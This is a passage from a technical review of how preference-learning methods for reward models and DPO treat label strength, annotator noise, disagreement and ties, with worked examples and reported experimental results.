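With soft labels, developers have to decide what probability a rating such as "slightly better" stands for. *Beyond Binary Preferences* gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values, but these are arbitrary. Developers could instead measure the probabilities by asking several people about the same pair or asking the same person twice. In the memory study's small retest, people repeated 74% of their "much better" choices, which suggests that 0.95 may be too high for "much better" in some tasks.

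### Learning where one label ends and the next begins

*Beyond Binary Preferences* criticises all three losses for not modelling how annotators choose a label, which is why developers have to pick the margins, weights and probabilities by hand. It proposes ordinal regression instead, a long-established statistical method for ordered categories. In this model, an annotator perceives the gap plus a logistically distributed random error, and thresholds divide the range of possible perceptions into labels.

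Take five labels, with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The probability that the perceived gap falls below a threshold t is σ(t − gap). For a true gap of 0.4 in A's favour, these probabilities are 13.0%, 28.9%, 52.5% and 75.0%, and subtracting each from the next gives the probability of every label:

| Label | Perceived gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B is much better | Below −1.5 | 13.0% |
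| B is slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 15.9% |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 23.6% |
| A is slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 22.5% |
| A is much better | Above 1.5 | 25.0% |

An annotator's most likely label can be "A is much better" even when the true gap lies in the "about equal" range. This can happen when the random error is large compared with the distance between thresholds, because the ranges for the outer labels have no outer limit. *Beyond Binary Preferences* nevertheless treats choosing the range that contains the gap and choosing the most probable label as equivalent ways to predict an annotator's answer.

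During training, the label "A is slightly better" pulls the estimated gap towards 1, the middle of its range, from either side. "About equal" pulls it towards 0, and "A is much better" always increases it. Weak labels are therefore evidence that A and B are close, as in the method of Wu and colleagues. Here, though, one random error determines both the direction and the strength of an answer, so wrong answers tend to be weak. At a true gap of 2, annotators who choose A call it much better 76% of the time, while the few who choose B call it much better only 39% of the time. Under the independence assumption of Wu and colleagues, the two percentages would be equal.

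#### Learned thresholds

The reward model learns the thresholds along with the rewards, but it needs a constraint. If every training pair already falls in the right range, scaling up all the rewards and thresholds by the same factor makes the fit look better. In the example, multiplying by ten gives a gap of 4 and thresholds at ±5 and ±15, which raises the probability of "about equal" from 24% to 73%. As with a vote of 100 to 0, no finite solution is best. The thresholds kept growing in a training run without a constraint, so the researchers added a penalty on their squared size.

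Thresholds that are wide relative to the random error mean that annotators apply the labels consistently. This penalty shrinks the thresholds, so it also makes the annotators look less consistent, and the learned values reflect the penalty as well as the annotators.

The researchers tried thresholds that mirror each other around zero and thresholds that could differ for the two answers. The mirrored version had the higher average score in ten of twelve comparisons. This makes sense if annotators mean the same thing by "much better" whichever answer they prefer. The mirrored version also has half as many thresholds to learn.

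*Beyond Binary Preferences* says an annotator gives the middle label, 0, when the two responses seem about equal or the annotator is unsure. In the HelpSteer2 data used in its experiments, however, a 0 comes from merging the labels of annotators who disagreed. The training and test sets together contain all 9,125 pairs, so the reward model evidently learned from these disagreements as if they were judgments of equality. That may be reasonable, since people often disagree about close pairs, but the disagreements could also reflect differences in taste.

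*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses "ordinal" in a different sense. Its reward model assigns each answer a probability for every score on a fixed scale, and the chance that A beats B is the chance that a score drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. The spread of an answer's scores represents the model's uncertainty about its quality. Training doesn't require annotators to state how strong their preferences are.

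#### How well it works

The main experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences* trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and a similar benchmark, RM-Bench. The mirrored version of ordinal regression won seven of the twelve resulting comparisons. It averaged 71.1% across all twelve, against 69.4% for loss scaling, 69.1% for the margin and 66.8% for soft labels. Loss scaling and the margin performed almost equally well, unlike in the test by Wang and colleagues.

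The researchers also compared ordinal regression with the usual loss, which ignores strength. With ordinal regression, errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282, and the average gap in favour of the worse answer, when the model was wrong, fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The smaller gaps are encouraging for reinforcement learning, where a confident mistake can badly distort what a language model learns. But the drop exaggerates the improvement, because the penalty on the thresholds keeps all the rewards small, including those for pairs the model gets right.

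Ordinal regression can also predict the strength label itself. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact label, out of seven, 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. To see whether the other methods had learned the same information, the researchers fitted thresholds to those methods' finished reward models. The best of these reached only 16.1% and 48.7%, which is worse than always answering 0. About 22% of all HelpSteer2 pairs have a score of 0 and another 33% have a score of −1 or 1, so always answering 0 would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one step about 55% of the time. The ordinal model beats that baseline, but its lead over the other methods may be partly due to how poorly the added thresholds worked.

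In a further test, the researchers replaced some of the HelpSteer2 labels with random ones. The average RewardBench score fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, and to 75.7% with half. Moving labels one step up or down at random did much less harm, and the score was 84.6% even when every label had moved. Such a move can turn a slight preference into a 0, but it can't reverse the preference. The benchmark score therefore apparently depends much more on the direction of the labels than on their exact strength.

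In this test, the score was 82.8% with a quarter of the labels moved, 82.9% with half, 80.8% with three quarters and 84.6% with all of them. Moving more labels shouldn't raise the score, so differences of two or three points can probably arise by chance between training runs. The researchers used a single random seed throughout, and ordinal regression's average lead over loss scaling was less than two points.

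## Noise that differs between items and between annotators

Few datasets ask annotators how sure they are, so a learner usually has to infer from the choices alone when they were guessing. Some prompts produce answers that are hard to judge, and some annotators pay less attention than others. A noise scale that varies across prompts and annotators can represent both, but it mostly can't be determined from the choices.

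### A free factor for every prompt

When a whole dataset shares one noise scale, researchers can set it to 1 without losing anything, because every utility gap is then in the same unit. This doesn't work when each prompt has its own noise scale s. If a learner triples s for one prompt and also triples the utilities of all answers to that prompt, every choice probability stays the same. It can pick a different factor for the next prompt, so there are as many free factors as prompts. Suppose annotators choose the better of two recipes and the better of two explanations of tenancy law 73% of the time each. Both utility gaps may be 1, with equal noise, or the gap between the legal explanations may be 5, with five times the noise. More votes on the same pairs would make the 73% estimate more precise but would not help distinguish these cases.

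The size of the reward gap between two answers matters once developers train on it. Under the usual RLHF objective with penalty weight β, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the better answer by e^(gap/β). If β is 0.5, that factor is about 7 for a gap of 1 and about 22,000 for a gap of 5.

### What a constant-noise fit recovers

If the noise varies only between prompts, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the noise scale fixed at 1 still fits perfectly. Dividing each utility by its prompt's noise scale gives utilities that reproduce every choice rate, and with enough data, fitting the model recovers them. Neither held-out accuracy nor a calibration check will reveal a problem. But each estimated gap is in units of that prompt's noise, so the estimated gap is 1 for legal explanations that are really 5 apart.

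Noise that varies between pairs within a prompt does break the model. The fit is then only the nearest approximation to the choice rates, which Pukdee and colleagues define as the one with the lowest average, over all comparisons, of

p · log(p / m) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − m)),

where p is the true choice rate for a pair and m is the rate the model predicts.

A small example shows how much this can distort the fit. Three answers A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The noise scale is 1 for A against B and for B against C, but 4 for A against C because those two answers are so different in kind. Annotators then choose the better answer 73% of the time in the two easy pairs and 62% of the time in the hard one. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit puts neighbouring utilities 0.5 apart and reverses these rates, predicting 62% for the easy pairs and 73% for the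 hard one. The true gap between A and B is 1. The fitted gap falls to 0.28 if annotators compare A with C ten times as often as the other pairs, and rises to 0.89 if they compare A with C a tenth as often. The fitted utilities therefore depend partly on how often the researchers chose to ask about each pair.

Collecting more data doesn't fix this. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues altered the choice rates so that no utilities could reproduce them, but kept the nearest Bradley–Terry model the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned utilities were at least as close to that model as with unaltered rates. But the predicted choice probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 with unaltered rates.

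They also show that a Bradley–Terry model is correct whenever, for each prompt, the winning answers come from one distribution and the losing answers come independently from another. Developers can meet this condition by generating good and bad answers separately. If they instead make each better answer by editing the worse one, the winner depends on the loser, and the model may well be wrong.

### Margins of known size

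To determine the noise scale, a learner needs some quantity whose size it already knows. Khorasani and colleagues use margins, with 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Their model gives each comparison the score

(gap − margin) / s.

One comparison isn't enough to determine both the gap and the noise scale. A score of 0.5 with a margin of 1 fits a gap of 1.5 and a noise scale of 1, but it also fits a gap of 2 and a noise scale of 2. If the same two answers appeared again with a margin of 3, the new score would be −1.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, so the two scores together determine both values.

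Khorasani and colleagues prove that the scores for a prompt determine its noise scale and gaps if and only if there is no way to assign each answer a number so that every margin equals the winner's number minus the loser's. Suppose A beats B by a margin of 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduce all three margins, so the utilities can account for them and the scores don't determine the noise scale. If A beats C by 3 instead, no such numbers exist and the scores do determine it. Strength labels that add up as in the first case, as a very careful annotator's might, therefore don't help determine the noise scale.

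In the training data that Khorasani and colleagues used, none of the 6,765 HelpSteer2 prompts and only 12 of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 prompts meet the condition. In 11 of those 12, the same pair of answers appears with different strengths, and in the other the comparisons form a closed loop. Nearly all the remaining prompts have a single pair of answers, and repeating a comparison with the same margin adds no new information about the noise scale, however many annotators take part. Even the 12 prompts don't fully satisfy the theorem, which assumes the scores are known, because real data contain only choices and strength labels.

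### One scale function for all prompts

Khorasani and colleagues therefore didn't estimate the noise scale prompt by prompt. They trained one small neural network to predict it from a summary of the prompt, so that similar prompts share what the data reveal about them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the prompts into five groups and train five trial language models, each on four of the groups, using DPO with margins.
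2. For each comparison, take the reward gap from the trial model that never saw its prompt, and subtract the margin.
3. Train the network to choose noise scales that make these differences fit best. Its outputs must lie between ½ and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts.
4. Freeze the network and train the final language model on −log σ((gap − margin) / s).

A large noise scale makes the final training gentler. When the gap equals the margin, the gradient that increases the gap has magnitude 1/(2s), where s is the noise scale. This magnitude is 1 when s is ½ and 0.25 when s is 2.

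The fixed mean keeps the noise scale from rising on every prompt at once. An earlier version learned the noise scale and the language model together without a fixed mean, and the scale rose almost to its ceiling of 2 on nearly every prompt. It rose because most gaps were still smaller than their margins, and dividing the shortfalls by a larger scale made them look smaller.

The learned noise scale improved the final model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained this way on HelpSteer3 with rewards averaged per token, beat ordinary DPO on 65.31% of 800 test prompts, as judged by a separate reward model. A control with the same margins and averaging but a constant noise scale beat DPO on 56.56%. In a direct comparison with the same judge, the learned scale beat the constant scale 57.69% of the time, with a 95% interval of 54% to 61%. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, GPT-4.1 compared each model's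 answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo. After a correction for length, the win rates were 21.62% for the learned scale, 17.83% for the constant scale and 16.39% for DPO. Each model comes from a single training run, so the interval doesn't include variation between training runs. The method also needs five extra models before the final one.

#### Why the fitted scale may not be annotators' noise

Khorasani and colleagues warn that the fitted scale may not equal the noise in people's choices. The network tends to raise the scale where the trial models' gaps fall short of the margins. The gaps may fall short because annotators were inconsistent or because the trial models are bad at that kind of prompt.

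The length of the answers can have the same effect. The researchers prove this for two prompts that differ only in how much their answers vary in length. When rewards are summed over the whole answer, the prompt with more varied lengths gets the larger noise scale, although annotators are no less sure about it. Averaging the reward per token removes the difference. In another example, two prompts have the same gap and margin, yet raising one noise scale and lowering the other reduces the loss. Different fitted scales therefore don't prove that the noise differs between prompts.

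The best reason for caution comes from an earlier variant, which trained a network to predict how widely annotators' strength labels were spread for each comparison. On prompts the network hadn't seen, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual spread. A smaller language model trained with the resulting scales still beat DPO on 56% of 400 prompts, and on 54% and 55% of 800 others in two separate training runs. Apparently a varying scale can help training even when it is almost unrelated to annotators' disagreement.

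### Anchors for the mean and the variance

Judgments about single answers can also supply a known unit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* studies reward models that predict a mean r and a standard deviation v for each answer, much as Thurstone's model would with a different error for every item:

P(A over B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(v(A)² + v(B)²)).

Multiplying every r and v by the same number leaves these probabilities unchanged. The paper addresses this by adding two anchors, which are fixed thresholds on the utility scale, and asking whether each answer exceeds them.

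Let the thresholds be 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". Suppose 84% of judgments put an answer above 0 and 50% put it above 1. In a normal distribution, half the judgments lie above the mean, and 84% lie above a point one standard deviation below it. The mean is therefore 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares were 69% and 50%, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2. In general, with thresholds t₁ and t₂ and shares converted to z₁ and z₂ by the inverse of Φ,

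v = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + v · z₁.

Preference datasets rarely include such judgments, so the researchers generated them. A reward model or a DeepSeek language model scored every answer, and two cut-offs divided the scores into low, middle and high. Each answer therefore has one machine-generated label instead of a share of human judgments. The standard deviation the model learns from these labels must partly reflect how hard the machine's score is to predict, which is different from how unsure people were.

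The anchors helped on most tests. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3, accuracy on RewardBench was 79.4% with the Bradley–Terry loss, 78.7% when the model also predicted a variance, and between 79.9% and 83.8% with anchors. After training on MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model scored 71.7% and the anchored versions scored between 78.4% and 82.1%. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the MultiPref model with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%. The models without anchors were trained without the machine-made scores, so some of the gain may come from the extra information rather than from a better-determined variance.

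Without anchors, the predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, and adding anchors weakened the correlation. The researchers also got better answers when they ranked several candidate answers to a prompt by a low quantile of the predicted distribution, which penalises answers with a large standard deviation.

### A quality score for each annotator

Noise can also belong to the person. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each annotator a quality q between 0 and 1. With probability q the annotator judges according to the Bradley–Terry model, and otherwise flips a coin:

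P(A over B) = q · σ(gap) + (1 − q) / 2.

This is the same curve as the reliability weights for DPO, with w = (1 + q)/2, but it applies to all of one annotator's answers. Because q can't fall below 0, the model can give an annotator's choices no weight but can never reverse them.

A low quality score and a large personal noise scale describe different failings. An annotator with a quality of 0.6 picks the better item 64% of the time when the gap is 1, and so does one who never flips coins but has a noise scale of about 1.75. When the gap is 5, the first annotator is right 80% of the time and the second 95%. Mistakes on obvious pairs are therefore a sign of inattention, while mistakes only on close pairs are a sign of trouble telling similar items apart.

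The method estimates items and annotators together by repeating two steps. It first works out how likely each answer is to be a real judgment. Suppose an annotator's current quality is 0.8. An answer to which the Bradley–Terry model gives a 90% probability is a real judgment with probability

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 88%.

For an answer with a 10% probability, the result is 44%. The method then re-estimates the items, weighting each answer by the resulting probability, and re-estimates each annotator's quality from the average of these probabilities over their answers. Priors keep the estimates from becoming extreme when an annotator has judged only a few pairs. No round can make the overall fit worse.

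The benefit was largest in a study of 28 image-compression systems, where one group of annotators had passed checks of their eyesight and screens and another had not. Aczel and colleagues resampled the annotators 10,000 times. The table shows how often each method agreed with the official ranking about which system came first. Crowd-BT is an older method that also models annotators' reliability.

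| Annotators | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | Quality scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| All | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

Screening the annotators helped far more than modelling them, but with quality scores, including the unscreened group made the results hardly any worse. The methods differed much less on the ranking as a whole. For the unscreened group, the correlation with the official ranking was 0.843 with quality scores and 0.837 without. At the time, Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, which sells such evaluations and paid for this study.

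Some unscreened annotators agreed with the final ranking less than half the time, and the model gave them low quality scores. Someone who flips a coin on 40 pairs has less than a 1% chance of agreeing with the ranking on 12 or fewer, so an annotator with that record has probably misread the instructions or prefers different qualities in the images. Setting their quality to zero treats their consistent answers as random and discards them.

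### Users who click without reading

Developers can also collect comparisons from a chatbot's ordinary users, who have no duty to read both answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careless ones without test questions. The two answers come from different language models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability p, a user with attentiveness a chooses it with probability

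½ + a · (p − ½).

A fully attentive user reaches p, and a user who clicks at random stays at 50%.

Here too, choices alone can't separate the two numbers. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive with p at 60%, or barely attentive (a = 0.2) with p at 100%. Cai and Li suggest asking experts to label a few dozen pairs to measure p. The algorithm then needs only how often each user picked the stronger model, not the prompts or answers.

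They tested this with 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model determined the attentive choices, and the rest were coin flips. They then trained a language model with DPO on the comparisons from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original model.

| Stronger model's win rate among attentive users | No filter | Filter by estimated attentiveness | Filter by true attentiveness |
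|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models are equally good, attentive and careless users both choose each model half the time, and the filter achieves nothing.

The simulation leaves out the hardest case, users with different tastes, because it uses the same reward model to generate every attentive user's preferences. A real user may read every word and still prefer the weaker model because it gives shorter answers. Users' questions also differ. If someone's questions are so easy that attentive people would prefer the stronger model only 60% of the time, and the algorithm uses 74%, it will estimate that user's attentiveness at 0.42 even if it is really 1. Cai and Li propose grouping users with similar prompts to reduce this error, but that doesn't help with users whose tastes differ.

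### Confident people who disagree

A learner can't safely infer doubt from split votes, because people who are sure of their answers may want opposite things. Suppose 60 annotators like short answers, 40 like long ones, and all of them find a medium answer nearly as good as their favourite. Their utilities are:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 annotators | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 annotators | 0 | 2 | 3 |

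At noise scale 1, each annotator chooses their favourite length over the opposite extreme 95% of the time, so each has little doubt. But as a group they choose short over long only 59% of the time, medium over short 51% and medium over long 64%. Each method above produces a different error when interpreting these votes.

A Bradley–Terry model with constant noise shrinks the gaps between answers. It puts short about 0.4 above long, although the two are 3 apart for every annotator. It puts medium only 0.1 above short, which suggests that the choice hardly matters, although a medium answer is 1 worse than a short one for the 60 annotators and 2 better for the 40. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* found such shrinkage in real data, where a reward model trained on vote shares gave smaller gaps than one trained on the majority's choices.

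A model with a flexible noise scale can fit the split by keeping the gap of 3 between short and long and setting the noise scale to about 8. The developer would conclude that this comparison is hard and give it less weight, although every annotator found it easy.

If no prior constrains the quality scores, the best fit on comparisons of short with long answers gives the 60 annotators in the majority a quality of 1 and the 40 in the minority a quality of 0. The minority's answers then have no effect on the result, even though they are as consistent as the majority's, and the model predicts that people choose the short answer 95% of the time.

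Real datasets contain many split votes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that answer length contributed to the splits they examined in MultiPref far more often than errors did. This is hard to reconcile with the view that split votes are mostly mistakes.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless count differences in interpretation as label noise. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, they train reward models with a method that leaves out answers whose labels conflict with those of similar answers. To estimate how much noise well-known datasets contain, they used Cleanlab, a program that looks for probable labelling errors. It flagged 3.6% of the samples in HelpSteer, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. The highest figures can't be taken as rates of human error, because a classifier that couldn't predict a two-way label at all would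 disagree with it about half the time, even if every annotator had answered carefully. Pan and colleagues also score answers one at a time, so a good answer that lost to a better one can look mislabelled.

Whether the confusion does harm depends on what the developer is building. If one chatbot must serve everyone, divisive answers and uncertain ones are both risky, and a low-quantile score penalises both. In the example, short answers have an average utility of 1.8 with a standard deviation of about 1.5 across annotators, while medium answers have a utility of 2 for everyone, so a low-quantile score favours medium answers by a wide margin. A personalised assistant should give short answers to the 60 and long answers to the 40, but a model that represents their disagreement as noise can't do that.

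Researchers can tell a minority taste from guessing if they keep each annotator's identity. They can fit a model to half of one person's choices and use it to predict the other half. The predictions will be right about half the time for someone who guesses, but much more often for someone who likes long answers, however few people share that taste. This takes dozens of comparisons per person, and it can't separate all the sources of inconsistency. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that a model with several conflicting utilities can describe either one person with mixed motives or a group of people who disagree.

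With too few answers per person, researchers can pool people who judge for similar reasons. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, form groups from annotators' written reasons, from an established list of human values, or from attributes such as age and location. Each group gets its own rewards and its own noise scale:

P(A over B) = σ((r(A, group) − r(B, group)) / s(group)).

People who want opposite things can then have opposite gaps, and the noise scale only has to account for inconsistency within a group. But multiplying a group's rewards and its noise scale by the same number still leaves every choice probability unchanged, so a large fitted noise scale could mean that the group's members often guess, or only that their rewards are in larger units.

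## Ties and the option not to choose

An annotator who has no clear preference but must pick a winner may click at random, follow a cue such as length, or go with a lean so slight that she would rather not act on it. In each case the form records an ordinary win. A third button for not picking a winner avoids this, but people mean several different things when they press it, and researchers need to know which.

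### Two models of a tie

In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties. Their annotator perceives the utility gap plus a random error, and calls a tie if the result is too close to zero. With the noise scale set to 1,

P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + θ · e^u(B))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) · P(A over B) · P(B over A).

The threshold θ is at least 1, and when θ = 1 the model has no ties and reduces to Bradley–Terry. If two items are equal and θ = 2, each wins with probability 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3, and they tie with probability (4 − 1) × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3. The model is an ordinal regression with three labels and cut-offs at ±log θ, which is about ±0.69 when θ = 2.

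Roger Davidson's model of 1970 gives the tie a term of its own, based on the geometric mean of the two strengths:

P(A over B) = e^u(A) / D

P(tie) = ν · √(e^u(A) · e^u(B)) / D,

where D is the sum of e^u(A), e^u(B) and the tie term. With ν = 1, equal items again give one third each, but the models part ways as the gap widens.

| Gap in A's favour | Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 (A / tie / B) | Davidson, ν = 1 (A / tie / B) |
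|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 1 | 58% / 27% / 16% | 51% / 31% / 19% |
| 3 | 91% / 7% / 2% | 79% / 18% / 4% |

The difference matters to anyone who wants to keep using a plain Bradley–Terry model. If Davidson's model is right, researchers can delete the ties and still recover the true gap, because the odds that one item beats the other are exactly e^gap when ties are excluded. If the Rao–Kupper model is right, deleting the ties raises the estimate of a true gap of 1 to 1.31. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side lowers that estimate under both models, to 0.90 under Rao–Kupper and 0.66 under Davidson.

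### "About equal" in robot learning

Robots can learn what people want by showing them two movements and asking which is better. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) adds a third answer, "About Equal", and a minimum perceivable difference δ, which is roughly the smallest reward gap a person notices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − gap))

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) · P(A over B) · P(B over A).

This is the Rao–Kupper model with δ = log θ, so a threshold of 2 is a minimum perceivable difference of 0.69.

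Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that each comparison carries little information, which is a problem in robotics because human answers are expensive. A choice between two options carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among three at most 1.58 bits.

People also seem to like having a third answer. Participants in a user study for *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) found questions with an "About Equal" option slightly but consistently easier than a sliding scale. The study didn't compare these questions with a forced choice, though, so part of the ease may come from not having to place a slider.

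The user study in *Asking Easy Questions* also asked people directly whether they could tell the two movements apart. This is worth asking separately because someone may see a difference clearly and not care about it.

### Indifferent, torn or uninformed

In both models, ties are most common when two utilities are equal, as when a guest is indifferent between two identical glasses of water. But people also decline to choose when they are torn or uninformed. A woman choosing between a job near her ageing father and a job she has wanted for years is torn because each is much better in a way that matters to her. The tenant choosing between two flats lacks a fact needed to decide.

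A small improvement to one option helps to tell these people apart. If the host adds a slice of lemon to one glass, the guest takes that one. If one employer offers £100 more a year, the woman is as torn as before. The tenant instead needs to find out whether the first flat really is quiet.

Flanigan and Si (2026) define the first two cases in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. In their model, a person has several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting family, and each adds evidence for A or for B. The model totals the evidence for each option separately. If the sum of the two totals is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the sum is large enough but the totals differ by less than a set fraction of it, the person is in conflict.

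If both thresholds are 0.25, a person with evidence of 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B is indifferent, because the total is only 0.15. A person with evidence of 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B is torn, because the total is 0.95 and the difference of 0.05 is well below a quarter of that. A Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a gap of 0.05. Flanigan and Si's model has no separate state for missing knowledge.

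Some annotation forms try to separate the reasons for not choosing an answer. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose "Tie" for equally good answers or "Both bad / cannot judge". The second option still combines annotators who judged both answers to be bad with those who could not judge them.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) proposes a label that records support, opposition and hesitation separately, and reports that it cut annotation time by 15.7%. A torn annotator could record half support and half opposition. But the three amounts in such labels normally add up to 1, so an annotator who records little support and little opposition has to record a lot of hesitation, whether she is indifferent or uninformed.

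### Who should get the kidney?

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of adding a third option. They asked Mechanical Turk workers which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, given each patient's age, number of dependants and alcohol consumption. Some participants could also answer "flip a coin".

In a pilot with 15 questions, 62 people could choose a coin flip instead of picking a patient, and 60 had to pick a patient. People with the coin-flip option used it for 275 of their 930 answers. The table shows the share of votes for the more popular patient in each pair.

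| How the votes are counted | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Coin available, coin flips dropped | 89% |
| Coin available, each flip counted as half a vote | 77% |
| No coin available | 83% |

The researchers found that neither shortcut reproduces the forced votes (p < 0.01 for both). If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped the coin picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when that option was unavailable.

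McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people are sometimes indecisive even when the patients aren't nearly equal. The overall figures don't quite show this, since someone with only a slight preference would also follow it when forced to choose. Better evidence comes from the question with the most coin flips, on which 35 people flipped, 22 chose one patient and 5 chose the other. A Rao–Kupper model fitted to those answers predicts that 71% would choose the more popular patient if they had no coin, but 54 of the 60 people without one did, or 90%. Apparently most people could tell which patient they favoured, but many didn't want the difference between the patients to decide who got the kidney.

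The same thing happened when the only difference between two patients was that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most of those who were allowed to flip a coin did so. Some may have thought a lottery was the fair way to decide, in which case flipping the coin was a considered answer rather than a sign of doubt.

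#### Which models fitted

For the main study, the researchers recruited 150 people, let them flip a coin instead of choosing, and kept the 132 who passed attention checks. Another 132 people had to choose. Everyone judged 40 random pairs. After dropping 26 people who never used the coin, the researchers fitted several models to half of each person's answers and compared the models on the other half.

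| Model: the person declines to choose when ... | Best for, coin group (106) | Best for, forced group (132) |
|---|---|---|
| the utilities are close | 29 | 26 |
| the utilities are far apart | 11 | 31 |
| both patients have low utility | 8 | 1 |
| both patients have high utility | 22 | 1 |
| neither patient is better on every feature | 0 | 2 |
| Ordinary logistic choice model | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | 1 | 6 |
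| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

The first model is Davidson's model in different units. It was the most successful of the five indecision models in the coin group, but was best for only 29 of 106 people. For another 22, the best model was one in which people hesitate because both patients seem deserving. The conflict model did badly, perhaps because it judges each patient only by the feature on which that patient compares worst. There were only 20 test answers per person, so some models came out best by luck.

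McElfresh and colleagues also argue that the difference-based models describe forced choices better than the ordinary model does. This may be an artefact of the fitting, which limited every utility weight to between −1 and 1. The two difference-based models count the utility gap between A and B twice, once in A's favour and once against B, so they can describe more consistent people within that limit. In the forced group, both had a median log-likelihood of −0.47 per answer (closer to zero is better). The ordinary model and the two based on high or low utility, which apparently count the gap once, scored −0.55 or −0.56.

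### What a forced answer conceals

Flanigan and Si see two problems with forced comparisons, and adding a third option helps with only one of them. The other arises when people's priorities concern a whole pattern of decisions. Suppose someone wants a rule for allocating kidneys that doesn't put a disproportionate share of the harm on any protected group. Her choice in one case depends on who receives kidneys in all the others, but she isn't told that. Flanigan and Si prove that, for the most extreme priorities of this kind, it is impossible even to detect that the priority exists from comparisons of single cases.

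A button for not choosing can help when annotators feel conflicted. Flanigan and Si reviewed 20 interviews from an earlier study in which each person talked through three kidney decisions. They found signs of indecision in 18 interviews, and in 8 of those the signs appeared in at least two of the three decisions. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." But the signs include hedging and going back and forth, which careful people may do before making a firm choice.

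To see how much forcing a choice harms learning, they simulated people who weigh five features of a candidate, and a learner that tries to recover the weights from their comparisons. When a simulated person was indifferent or torn, one of three rules determined the choice. The table shows the average share of the available utility lost under the learned rule, over 40 sets of weights.

| How the undecided person picks | Loss in a typical decision | Loss in the worst decision |
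|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5% | 21% |
| By the most important feature that separates the candidates | 1.1% | 17% |
| The candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

So forced answers did little harm to typical decisions but could badly distort unusual ones. The error in the learned weights was also 14% to 24% of the largest possible, which matters if a developer wants to use the weights to tell people what they value.

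#### What indecision reveals

When the simulated people could report indecision, the learner needed far fewer questions. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights, which can't exceed 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for a learner that received only definite, undistorted answers and 0.34 for one that threw away the undecided answers.

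Reports of indecision help because a choice only shows which side of a line the user's preference weights lie on, while a report of conflict places them in a band around that line. A single "undecided" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for indifference and conflict. A developer might still want separate buttons, because an indifferent user will accept either outcome, while a conflicted user may want to be consulted.

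These gains are probably larger than real annotators would produce. Flanigan and Si warn that people may press the button to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the benefit may shrink if the learner doesn't choose its questions carefully. Their simulated people also never give a definite answer when the total evidence is below the indifference threshold, so every definite answer means that the evidence was above it. Real people would sometimes give a definite answer below the threshold by accident. The learner did almost as well when it had to estimate the thresholds, but it still assumed that nobody makes this mistake.

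### Ties in reward models

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds both tie models into DPO. In the Rao–Kupper version, the loss for a win is

−log σ(gap − log θ),

which is the margin loss with the same margin for every pair. The loss for a tie is, up to a constant,

−log σ(gap − log θ) − log σ(−gap − log θ),

which is smallest when the gap is 0.

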